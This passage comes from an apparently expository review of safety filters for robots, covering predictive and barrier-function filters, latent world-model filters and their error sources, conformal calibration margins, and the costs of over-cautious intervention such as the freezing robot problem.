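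The results are impressive for a car at the limit of its grip, but the safety guarantee is incomplete. Tearle and colleagues softened the track limits so that the optimisation would always have a solution, and they don't report how many violations occurred over many laps. Their proof for the terminal set covers a bend of constant curvature but not the join between two bends, though they found that the car handled the joins in practice. A motion-capture system supplied the car's position, as it did for Winfield's e-pucks, and the planning ran on a laptop. Filters that have only camera images need a different kind of model.

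### Reachability and barrier functions

Two other methods do the same job, and Wabersich and colleagues compare all three in their review. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the continuous counterpart of the safety games behind shields. It computes the largest possible safe set in advance, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which rules out exact solutions for most robots. The second method uses a control barrier function, a formula *h* that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows an input only if *h* falls no faster than a chosen constant γ times its present value, so the machine has to slow its approach as it nears the edge.

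For the car, *h* could be the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop, so *h* starts at 2 metres. With γ = 1 per second, the filter would make the car brake immediately at 4 metres per second squared. With γ = 10, it would let the driver accelerate. Checking the condition takes very little computation, but a valid *h* is hard to find for a complicated machine, and the check covers only the present instant.

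Wabersich and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated pendulum that had to stay nearly upright while the proposer pushed it as hard as possible one way and then the other. The predictive filter changed the proposed inputs less than the other methods did when it looked one second ahead, but more than they did when it looked only a tenth of a second ahead. It also needed far more computation. An idealised filter that knew every future proposal did much better than any of these methods, overriding the proposer only during the first two seconds.

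Many newer designs are hybrids. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three whose safety guarantee comes from a backup controller, and compares them by the states in which each one leaves the proposer's actions unchanged.

### Physical robots in 2025 and 2026

In the most thorough recent test, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025, *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*) used a filter on a robot arm working within reach of people. The arm was controlled by neural networks that had learned tasks by imitating people. The filter keeps the arm on the path the network chose and changes only the speed, rather than searching for the closest safe input. Before each short movement, it checks that the arm could still brake to a safe stop along that path, wherever the person might move in the meantime. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping motion that passed. The recursive-feasibility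 argument uses an old plan in the same way.

In the sorting task, the arm could not be moving if contact was possible. In the other two tasks, contact was allowed if the impact energy stayed below a limit, which for a fork near the face was a thousandth of a joule. The team ran 30 trials of each combination:

| Task and network | Success, no filter | Success, filter | Unsafe time, no filter | Unsafe time, filter |
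|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | 77% | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| Taking blocks from a hand | 100% | 97% | 32% | 0% |
| Taking blocks from a hand, second network | 77% | 80% | 41% | 0% |
| Feeding | 63% | 63% | 85% | 0% |

"Unsafe" here means that harmful contact was possible given how fast people can move, not that the arm hit anyone. The feeding trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth; the team also fed a real person but collected no figures. Even so, the filter removed every violation with almost no loss in task performance, and a difference of three percentage points is a single trial.

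A barrier-function filter scored 43% on the sorting task, against 80% for the braking filter. It pushed the arm sideways, away from the person, into positions that were absent from the network's training data and that it often couldn't recover from. Even the smallest change to an input at one instant can have a large effect on the task. Delaying a learned proposer on a familiar path may be much less disruptive than keeping it on schedule but moving it into unfamiliar positions.

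For walking robots, the hard part is finishing the prediction in time. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that changes where a four-legged robot puts its feet, so that it doesn't tread on things like phones and cables. Roughly three times a second, the filter simulates the robot's whole body about five footsteps ahead and tries hundreds of alternatives, while the robot keeps walking by following the most recent plan.

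In simulation, more computation improved the plans but led to more contact with obstacles, because the robot had moved by the time each plan was ready. When the team doubled the number of rounds of optimisation from three to six, one version's planned violations fell from 9.1 to 6.5. But planning time rose from 259 to 639 milliseconds, and the number of time steps in which the robot touched an obstacle rose from 28.6 to 45.8. All the runs on the real robot succeeded, with the obstacles' positions supplied in advance. Shirwatkar and colleagues state that their method has no safety guarantee.

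Another way to save time is to do the predicting beforehand. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to approximate the reachability calculation for a full-sized car. They concentrated the training on trajectories that only just stay on the track, where the filter's decisions are difficult. The filter corrects a human driver in about 3 milliseconds, but the safe set is now an estimate.

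Two further demonstrations show how filters behave when their safety guarantees do not fully hold. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a real drone commanded to fly straight down a cluttered hallway went around obstacles and over one, then hovered at a dead end. Modelling errors sometimes pushed its barrier function slightly below zero, but the drone never violated the underlying constraints. *FAITH* (2026) describes a filter for a humanoid robot that may fall when someone pushes it. If the filter finds no safe option, it tries to minimise the predicted peak harm. The robot kept its balance and avoided nearby boxes after a light push, but the demonstrations produced no statistics.

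### Compared with the consequence engine

Winfield's engine simulates each action for only ten seconds, so it can approve an action that makes harm in the eleventh second unavoidable. The terminal set prevents this if the model is correct.

The two also choose actions differently. The engine tests thirty predefined actions and would miss a safe one that wasn't on its list. The filter searches a continuous range, so it can choose an action like "brake at 2.1" that a designer would be unlikely to list.

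The engine handles people better. Its model of a proxy human was crude but good enough for a rescue. The filter on Römer and colleagues' robot arm treats a person as a region that could spread in any direction at up to a maximum speed, which is a sound way to avoid hitting someone whose intentions are unknown. But like most shields, the filter isn't required to rescue anyone, and it has no information about whether the person wants the green blocks, is about to fall, or would like the robot to hurry up.

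As with a shield, an engineer could add a rule that protects the person, but f would then have to predict how people respond to the machine's actions. *Human-AI Safety* gives the example of a filter that changes an AI system's advice to a person to specify a microwave-safe bowl. To detect that the original advice was dangerous, the filter would have to predict which bowl the person would use.

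## Learned world models and filters that allow for their errors

A predictive safety filter needs equations for f. Engineers can write good ones for a car or a drone, but nobody has good ones for an open bag of sweets that a robot is lifting by the wrong end. The bag crumples, the sweets slide over one another, and the cameras can't see most of them. Anyone who watches the video can still tell when the sweets have spilled.

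Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter from that kind of judgement in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Their latent safety filter learns both the world model and the meaning of "unsafe" from recordings.

### From camera images to a safety score

An encoder first compresses each camera image into a set of numbers called a latent. For the bag of sweets, the team used an existing encoder that produces 384 numbers for each of 256 image patches.

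A second network, the transition model, takes the recent latents and an action and predicts the next latent. Training adjusts the network to shrink the difference between each prediction and the latent of the image that actually came next. This stage requires no labels. The team used 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of the robot picking up the bag safely and 150 of it spilling sweets. Feeding each predicted latent back into the transition model produces a longer prediction, which researchers call an imagined rollout.

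The team then labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier, ℓ, on the latents. The classifier gives a latent *z* a positive score if the scene is acceptable and a negative one if it is a failure.

The classifier only detects sweets that are already on the table, which is too late. The filter therefore needs a value function, *V*, which measures how close the robot will come to failure even if it does its best from now on:

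*V*(*z*) = min{ ℓ(*z*), the highest *V*(*z*′) that any action can reach }

where *z*′ is the next latent. Suppose the robot has just yanked the bag upward. No sweets have fallen yet, so the classifier's score is +0.5. But every available action now leads to a spill that scores −1. The value is the smaller of 0.5 and −1, so it is −1, and the filter should have refused the yank.

Reinforcement learning estimates *V* from imagined rollouts, so this step requires no more real spills. The same training produces the fallback, a safety policy that picks the action with the highest value. When the robot is running, the filter encodes the current images, predicts the latent that the proposed action would lead to, and looks up that latent's value. If the value is above a threshold (0.3 on the real robot), the action goes ahead. Otherwise the safety policy takes over. Some filters instead simulate the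 proposed actions several steps ahead at run time, without a value function, and switch to a prepared fallback if the predicted chance of failure gets too high at any step.

In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one failed attempt, the value function detected the failure at step 14, when the blocks were starting to tip, while the classifier detected it at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 trials, a red block fell in 36% of attempts without the filter and 20% with it, and the share of successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%.

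On the real robot, the filter stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upward and slowed side-to-side movements without preventing them. A poorly trained controller often spilled about 85% of the bag's contents. When anything spilled with the filter on, the loss was less than 5% in all but one run. No hand-written rule about distances could have done this. But a failure rate of 20% is far from a guarantee, and Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfectly computed filter would offer assurance only relative to the data used to train the model and the classifier.

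### Five ways the model can be wrong

A world model's dynamics can be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives and then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, so it travelled farther in each step than the model predicted. All the earlier latent filters they tested let the car hit an obstacle.

The sensors can also fail to measure the quantity that determines safety. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With an infrared camera as well as a colour camera, it did so in all 20 trials. A filter trained on colour images alone failed in 85% of them. The colour image removed only about 22% of the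 uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80% for the infrared image.

In the second task, the robot tipped an opaque bottle that might be full of rice or empty. The colour camera showed a spill clearly once it had happened, but not what was in the bottle beforehand. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the colour-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, this happened only once.

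An engineer who writes the state variables by hand knows that temperature is missing from the list, but a learned latent has no such list to inspect. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe scene and an unsafe one produce the same latent, the filter must give both the same verdict. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy found that training with the extra sensor helped even when the robot later ran on colour images alone, though the robot also became more cautious.

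A hazard can be missing from a world model's training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that must stay out of a purple rectangle. None of the training images showed the car inside it. When the model was used to predict what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car vanished and reappeared somewhere safe. Such predictions give a filter no basis for stopping the car from entering the rectangle.

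Sometimes the model has data on the hazard but not on the situation that leads to it. Seo and colleagues also tested a robot that pulls blocks out of a Jenga tower. Their recordings included 90 failures, but a tower can fall in far more ways than that.

The fifth source of error is people who don't behave as the model predicts. They are a special case because they may be reacting to the robot.

### Two robots on a pavement

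Winfield's two robots, which sometimes sidestepped into each other's way when they met head-on, are a simple example. In Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018), Winfield reports that this happened in between 1 in 10 and 1 in 5 simulated trials.

If both robots are in the middle of the pavement and predict a collision, one may step to its left and the other to its right, which puts them on the same side. Both engines then predict another collision, and both robots step back. In one trial this went on until each robot had turned five times. The starting directions varied a little at random, which Winfield thinks almost certainly explains why some trials produced a dance and others didn't. The team was still trying to work out what ended the dances.

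Each robot's own move helped make its prediction false, so better sensors wouldn't have prevented this. A more sophisticated model of the other robot would have to include that robot's prediction of the first, which depends on the first robot's prediction of the other, and so on. When the other agent is a person, there is no code to show how many levels of prediction they use.

### Why optimistic errors are the dangerous ones

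A world model's errors can also make a filter reject safe states. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left. The filter classed states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. On its own, this kind of error only makes the car more cautious, like the wrong refusals that Winfield described.

An optimistic error delays the intervention. Suppose a robot is pulling a bag of sweets the wrong way, and the true value of its situation starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.1 at each step. With a threshold of 0.3, an accurate filter intervenes after five steps. If the filter's estimate is 0.4 too high, it intervenes after nine steps, when the true value is −0.1 and a spill is already unavoidable. On a robot that acts 15 times a second, the delay is about a quarter of a second. The filter's log will record that it detected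 the danger, even though it acted too late to prevent the spill. The wet-road car had the same problem, because its filter overestimated the brakes.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a world model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner has twenty candidate actions, all unsafe, and the filter has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each one. If those mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one action passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The filter's error rate on single actions can therefore greatly understate how often a planner will find an unsafe action that passes. Mistakes by one model usually aren't independent, so the real figure may be lower, but a planner that searches more actions still has more chances to find a mistake.

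### Turning past mistakes into a margin

Engineers can measure the errors they can't remove and leave a margin for them. Conformal calibration does this with held-out data, which are recordings not used to train the model. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) describe the standard method in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, then explain where it fails.

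Take the care robot and the man in the armchair. The robot's model predicts the man's path as he gets up, and a team has nineteen held-out recordings of him doing so. For each recording, they note the largest distance, at any moment, between his predicted and his real position. In centimetres, from smallest to largest, the errors are:

4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 29, 43

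The team wants a margin that is large enough at least 90% of the time, so the allowed miss rate α is 0.1. With *N* recordings, the margin is the *k*-th smallest error, where

*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Here *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the eighteenth error is 29 centimetres. The robot plans as if the man could be anywhere within 29 centimetres of his predicted path.

The next time the man gets up, there will be twenty errors. If nothing sets that occasion apart from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from first to twentieth. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the eighteen smallest, in which case it can't be larger than 29 centimetres.

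This works for any model, however bad, because a worse model gets a wider margin. A stricter guarantee can require more data. For 95%, *k* is 19 and the margin grows to 43 centimetres. For 99%, *k* is 20, but there are only nineteen errors, so no finite margin is enough. The team would need at least 99 recordings.

### When the guarantee lapses

The 90% guarantee holds only on average, across occasions that resemble the recordings. If the man stumbles one time in twenty, the margin could be too small for every stumble and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also doesn't limit how far off the prediction can be when the margin is too small.

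The proof assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. If the man hurts his knee or somebody puts down a thick rug, the nineteen recordings describe a situation that no longer exists. The margin stays at 29 centimetres, but its error rate is then unknown.

The filter can also break this condition by itself. Suppose the robot waited by the door in all the recordings. With a margin of only 29 centimetres, it can now pass close to the chair, and the man may hesitate, hurry or reach out to the robot. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the robot's plan depends on the margin, the man's behaviour depends on the plan, and the correct margin depends on the man's behaviour. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this effect "endogenous distribution shift".

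Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose changing the plan in stages. A car might begin with a margin of 2 metres around a pedestrian's predicted path, wide enough to be safe under its first plan. It drives that plan repeatedly and measures how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths. Before it adopts a less cautious plan, it adds an allowance for how much the change could alter their behaviour. If changing the car's acceleration by 1 metre per second squared can shift a pedestrian's path by at most 30 centimetres, a plan that changes it by half as much needs an extra 15 centimetres. The safety guarantee then carries over from one plan to the next. However, someone has to supply the 30-centimetre limit, and it is hard to establish how strongly people can react to a car.

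The same thing can happen with no people around. A filter's interventions move a robot into positions that its calibration recordings may not include, because no filter was overriding the controller when the team made them.

### Using disagreement as a warning

Seo and colleagues tried to make a filter detect when its own model's predictions are unreliable. They trained several networks on the same data to predict the next latent. The networks' predictions tend to differ where the data are sparse and agree elsewhere. The filter treats any step with too much disagreement as a failure, just like a fallen block, so the value function steers the robot away from such steps in advance.

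They used conformal calibration to set the threshold for "too much". In the simulated car test, raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. However, they could calibrate only on familiar recordings, because unfamiliar cases are by definition missing from the data. The guarantee therefore limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, but not how many unfamiliar ones it misses.

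In a simulated task, a robot had to pull out the middle block of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The team ran it from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Despite the improvement, these networks, like those of Gronauer and colleagues, can all make the same mistake. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a systematic reason for this in a popular type of latent world model. When they started imagined rollouts from unfamiliar states, the predictions drifted back toward familiar ones. The networks then agreed again, although the predicted scene had little to do with what would have happened. Where the familiar states were also high-reward ones, the model predicted too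 much reward. The evidence for the drift comes partly from inspecting plots, and the researchers describe it as observations rather than definitive findings. Still, the drift fits the example of the car that jumped out of the purple rectangle. If most recordings show things going well, a model that drifts toward familiar states will also drift toward predicting good outcomes.

### Learning from the last wrong prediction

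Cao and Bansal's filter directly measures the world model's prediction error at each step, as the distance between the latent the model predicted and the latent the encoder then computes from the real image. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around the model's next prediction. It then searches within that radius for the latent with the lowest safety value and judges the proposed action by that worst case. While the model is accurate, the radius stays small and the filter rarely interferes.

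The radius comes from an adaptive form of conformal calibration that *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced for data that change over time. After each step, the filter updates its working miss rate:

new α = old α + λ × (target α − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 if it didn't. Cao and Bansal used a target of 0.2 and a step size λ of 0.05. A miss therefore lowers the working rate by 0.04, which widens the next radius, and each hit raises it by 0.01. Four hits cancel one miss, so in the long run the radius is too small about one time in five.

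This holds even if conditions change, because the rule keeps correcting itself. With these settings, the miss rate over *T* steps can differ from 20% by at most 17/*T*. After 100 steps it could be anywhere from 3% to 37%, and after 1,000 steps it must be within 1.7 percentage points of 20%. But the guarantee covers only the average over time, so the misses could all come in the second before a collision.

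The filter also has a maximum radius, because a search that goes too far from the prediction finds latents that don't correspond to any physical scene. Cao and Bansal set this maximum with ordinary conformal calibration, which again requires new runs to resemble the old ones. For their hardware tests, the combined theorem guarantees with at least 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 45% of steps, plus the 17/*T* term. This guarantee is very weak, and the experiments are much better evidence for the method than the theorem.

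The error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery patch. The radius grew, the worst-case value fell, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. The disagreement score from Seo and colleagues' method stayed below its threshold until the crash and looked no different inside the patch than outside it. Another method, which checks whether the value function is consistent with its training target, also missed the change because both came from the same wrong model.

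In the hardware experiment, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The team replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws with each of four filters under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. In ordinary conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed throws. When the images reached the world model ten frames (two-thirds of a second) late, the best of the other filters rescued half as many as Cao and Bansal's. The search for the worst case roughly doubled the computing time to 40 milliseconds per step, which is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

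In one set of tests, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase while the team disturbed the world model's timing. The disagreement filter had fewer failures in these tests, but it often stalled and left the task unfinished. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate, although it left more runs unfinished than in ordinary conditions. After the filter pulled the arm back, the controller had to continue from a position it had never trained for.

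Their method widens the radius only after a surprise. It starts every run at the maximum radius to allow for this, but a sudden change later could cause an accident before the filter has adjusted. The surprise must also show up in the latent. If a colour camera can't detect hot wax, the latents may match the predictions perfectly while the wax burns.

### Planning with room for every error

Cao and Bansal's filter checks one step at a time, while Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, build the error margins into a whole plan. They calibrate how wrong a single prediction can be, with larger margins in states where the model is less reliable. Then they calculate how those errors could add up along the plan and how much a feedback controller could correct them. This gives a tube of latents around the plan, like the tubes in Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter. The planner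 accepts a plan only if the whole tube avoids the states a calibrated classifier marks as unsafe. The tube must also stay in the region the calibration data cover, which stops the planner from relying on unfamiliar predictions.

To give a guarantee for a plan of *T* steps, they divide the allowed failure probability by *T*. If the allowed risk is 10% over 20 steps, each step gets 0.5%, which requires at least 199 recorded transitions by the earlier formula.

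They tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 35 different starts and goals for each. These are the shares of runs that stayed safe:

| Task | With tubes | Without tubes | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm with a forbidden range of angles outside a narrow band | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a cube without lifting the gripper above 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Two arms moving a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% |

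The planner without tubes had the same constraints but treated its predictions as exact. On the cube task, this made it unsafe in most runs. The rope planner reached its goal in 89% of runs with tubes, compared with 92% without them.

Nath and colleagues also moved a rope with real robot arms, but they used the planner without tubes, so the safety results come only from simulation. Planning took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step on a powerful desktop computer, which is too slow to catch a falling vase. Their theorem assumes that prediction errors during operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. They tried to make this plausible by collecting the calibration data from runs with many different starts and goals, but the planner's choice of actions still affects which errors occur.

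### Checking the prediction in metres

A latent has no units, so it is hard to tell if a margin in latent space is generous or tiny. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, therefore convert the predictions back into physical quantities before judging them. (JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is a type of world model that learns to predict latents instead of pixels.) Their system parks simulated vehicles using an overhead camera image. One network turns the predicted rollout into positions and angles, and another marks the areas of the current image the vehicle must not enter.

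They calibrated the positions and angles on 1,000 held-out drives with α = 0.05. They scaled the errors so that metres and degrees were comparable, took the largest error from each drive, and based the margin on the 951st smallest of these 1,000 errors. One margin therefore covers the whole predicted path. This matters most for a tractor with a trailer, where a small error in the angle between them can swing the back of the trailer into a parked car.

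The shield then tests each proposed manoeuvre piece by piece. It keeps the longest opening section after which the vehicle could still stop safely, allowing for the margin throughout, and replaces the rest with braking. The planner tries hundreds of manoeuvres in each round and averages the good ones. The average of two safe paths around an obstacle can go straight through it, so the shield also checks the averaged manoeuvre.

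Each task had 96 parking scenarios. The table shows how often the vehicle parked successfully:

| Task | No shield | Shield without margin | Shield with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 75.0% | 78.1% | 84.4% |
| Tractor and trailer | 60.4% | 72.9% | 82.3% |
| Car in a photorealistic car park | 84.4% | 97.9% | 99.0% |

None of the 288 trials with both the shield and the margin had a violation. Without the shield, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer runs ended with the vehicle colliding, jackknifing or leaving the permitted area. The margin improved both caution and success, two goals that usually conflict.

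A clean record over 288 trials is good evidence, though not of very high reliability. A system that failed in 1% of runs would have about a 6% chance of producing the same record. The formal guarantee is also narrower than the results suggest:

- It promises at least 95% safety for one plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning, whereas the real system replans every 0.2 seconds.
- It covers errors in the predicted motion but not in the map of forbidden areas.
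- It assumes that everything else in the car park stays still, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who walks behind the trailer.
- The calibration drives used actions from experts and existing controllers, while the planner picks the best of hundreds of its own.

The last item is the twenty-candidates problem again. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't hold for all the planner's candidate plans at once, and that applying it to the chosen plan requires an extra assumption.

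A more conservative design doesn't use the learned model to decide what is safe. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* uses a separate shield that relies on an exact description of the robot's shape, joints and braking distance. Learned predictions rank the actions, which raised success by 7 percentage points over the shield alone in 600 simulated episodes. But the predictions still missed 14% of collisions, compared with 21% in the comparison system, which is a good reason not to base the shield on them. The drawback is that somebody has to write the shield's rules in terms of geometry and motion, and nobody knows how to do that for an object like a bag of sweets.

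## The cost of intervening too often

Every margin for error makes a filter refuse more actions, including some that would have been safe. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) measured this drawback by sending a robot down a busy corridor with and without a consequence engine.

### Five robots in the way

Six e-pucks shared a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide. One had to drive 2 metres from the left end to the right. The other five started at random positions and angles along the way and moved like the proxy humans in the rescue experiments. Here they represented people looking at their phones as they walk.

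The engine classed an action as dangerous if its simulation brought another robot within 22 centimetres at any moment. It scored each action for progress toward the goal, then subtracted a hundred times the highest available score from each dangerous one. The robot then took the action with the best total. To save computing time, the engine ignored actions and robots outside an area around its own robot.

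Without the engine, the robot drove straight for its goal and swerved only when something came within a few centimetres. The team ran each controller 54 times on real robots and 88 times in simulation, using the same starting positions for both. These are the averages:

| | Real, no engine | Real, engine | Simulated, no engine | Simulated, engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time within 22 cm of another robot | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
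| Distance driven | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

On the real robots, the engine cut the share of time spent too close to others by 92%, but the trip took 61% longer and covered 37% more distance. The engine added 12 seconds to each trip and reduced the time the robot spent too close to others by a little over 4 seconds, from about 5 to about 0.6. The longer route accounts for about 7 of the extra 12 seconds. The robot spent the rest turning, slowing down or waiting, and Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018) confirms that it sometimes chose to stand still.

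The extra time is justified if the 22 centimetres matter. The infrared sensors already prevented collisions in the runs without the engine, so the engine increased the space between robots but did not reduce the number of crashes.

The simulated runs understated the remaining risk about sixfold, at 0.35% against 2.0%. In those runs, the same simulator produced both the engine's predictions and the events it was predicting, so the predictions were almost perfect. Any filter will look safer than it is if its designers test it only in the simulator it uses to predict. Blum and colleagues also discarded the 10 to 20% of simulated runs in which a simulator fault left robots stuck on walls or on each other.

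The size of the margin matters too. A robot that needs 22 centimetres on each side needs a gap of 44 centimetres, nearly half the width of the corridor. Without the engine, the time the robot spends too close to others rises steadily as the margin grows. With the engine, it can stay out of danger until the margin no longer fits between the other robots, and then it can't avoid danger at all. In early tests, 20 centimetres was just below that limit. A designer who chose 40 centimetres for extra safety would have set a margin the robot couldn't keep in that corridor.

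### Looking too far ahead

A longer simulation horizon can also make every action look dangerous. Suppose another robot has a 5% chance of coming too close in each simulated second. An action then has a 60% chance of passing a ten-second check, a 5% chance of passing a one-minute check and almost no chance of passing a five-minute one. Blum and colleagues point out that an engine that simulated infinitely far ahead would almost certainly find danger after every action, effectively paralysing the robot.

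Most of those distant dangers are poor reasons to refuse an action. The engine simulates the robot carrying out one action to the end, but the real robot chooses a new action twice a second, so it has about twenty more decisions before it reaches a danger ten seconds away. A predictive safety filter avoids this problem because it needs to find only one safe way to continue after the action.

A strict veto would leave the paralysed robot with no action it could take. Under the corridor robot's scoring rule, if the engine predicted danger everywhere and every action lost the same number of points, their ranking wouldn't change. The robot would then choose the action that made the most progress, as it would without the engine.

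To solve this, the team gave each action its own horizon, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. When an action passes, the engine lengthens its horizon by 50% for the next cycle. When it fails, the engine shortens the horizon by 20% and immediately simulates the action again. For example, an action that leads to an encounter in ten seconds fails at a horizon of 15 seconds, fails again at 12 and passes at 9.6. If the engine keeps shortening the horizon down to the minimum, only an encounter in the first 7.5 seconds can rule an action out.

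Blum and colleagues also considered giving a smaller penalty to dangers further in the future. They didn't need to, because their computer could simulate only about ten seconds ahead for each action. With the same rule, a faster computer could have made the robot worse at its job by simulating further ahead.

### The freezing robot problem

In a dense crowd, a robot can freeze even with a short horizon. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes this as the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours even though there is usually a way through.

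Trautman shows that even perfect predictions of individuals wouldn't solve this problem. Researchers had tried to improve those predictions because uncertainty seemed the obvious cause. If a planner allows for each person being anywhere in a circle that grows with time, the circles soon fill the room. But suppose the planner has perfect predictions, and four people are walking toward the robot shoulder to shoulder. If it takes their paths as fixed, it still finds no gap. Adding people to the same space can only make the best remaining route worse.

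People get through such crowds by making room for each other. A planner that predicts everyone's path first and then looks for a gap doesn't account for how people will respond to the robot.

Trautman instead predicts the robot and the people together. The method starts with a probability for each individual path and multiplies these together. Then, for every pair at every moment, it multiplies by

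1 − α exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how far the effect reaches and α sets its strength. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two paths meet and almost 1 if they stay far apart. Futures in which people and robot walk into each other become very unlikely, and the most likely future is one where both bend their paths a little. The robot follows its own part of that future. If someone doesn't move aside, new observations gradually outweigh the assumption that they will, and the robot goes around them.

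Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime for *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot had to cross 6 metres of floor. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither was making progress toward avoiding the other, and the operator had to stop the robot.

The planner that predicted people separately, and so did not account for cooperation, was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the planner that predicted people and robot together. The first planner had trouble finding a path through the crowd and tried to creep along the walls, but its steering wasn't precise enough to avoid hitting them.

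A third planner drove straight ahead and slowed down whenever a collision was likely. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin out. Trautman and colleagues say that a stationary robot is hard for people to interpret, because it could be waiting for them or switched off. Rather than stop, their cooperative robot turned on the spot to look for a gap. One customer kept stepping in front of it as it turned, which the team called the "robot dance".

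The operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved. Cooperation was also not enough above 0.8 people per square metre, when people were standing almost shoulder to shoulder and both planners usually failed.

The same mistake can happen with only one person. In *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) describe a robot and a pedestrian meeting at a door wide enough for both. If the robot's planner predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight through without making room, the robot dodges unnecessarily. This is a single illustrative case, but it suggests that crowd density isn't enough to predict when a robot will be too cautious.

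Robots using newer methods freeze much less. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduce freezing by having the robot follow groups of pedestrians going its way. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a simulated robot with a penalty for getting close to people, and made the penalty smaller in denser crowds. With 21 pedestrians in a space 3 metres square, the robot was stationary less than 1% of the time and reached its goal without a collision in 86.4% of runs. A standard geometric planner did so in 74.8%, even though it had everyone's exact position and speed. The learned robot reached its goal in nearly all its runs, but in about one in eight it hit somebody on the way.

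### When safe and unsafe cases look the same

A latent safety filter can't distinguish a safe case from an unsafe one with the same latent, so if it refuses the unsafe case, it also refuses the safe one. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, published in November 2026, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measure how many safe actions these filters refuse for this reason.

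Two recorded moments almost never produce exactly the same latent, so they sort similar latents and actions into groups called cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazardous action. Here is a small invented example:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazardous actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 0 |
| C | 15 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 9 |

Suppose a filter makes one decision for each cell. To accept none of the ten hazardous actions, it must refuse everything in C and D, including 20 of the 100 safe actions. Refusing only those two cells is enough, so the lowest possible rate of false refusals is 20%, which equals the overlap. The same reasoning proves the general case, since a filter that accepts no hazard must refuse every cell containing one, along with all the safe actions in that cell.

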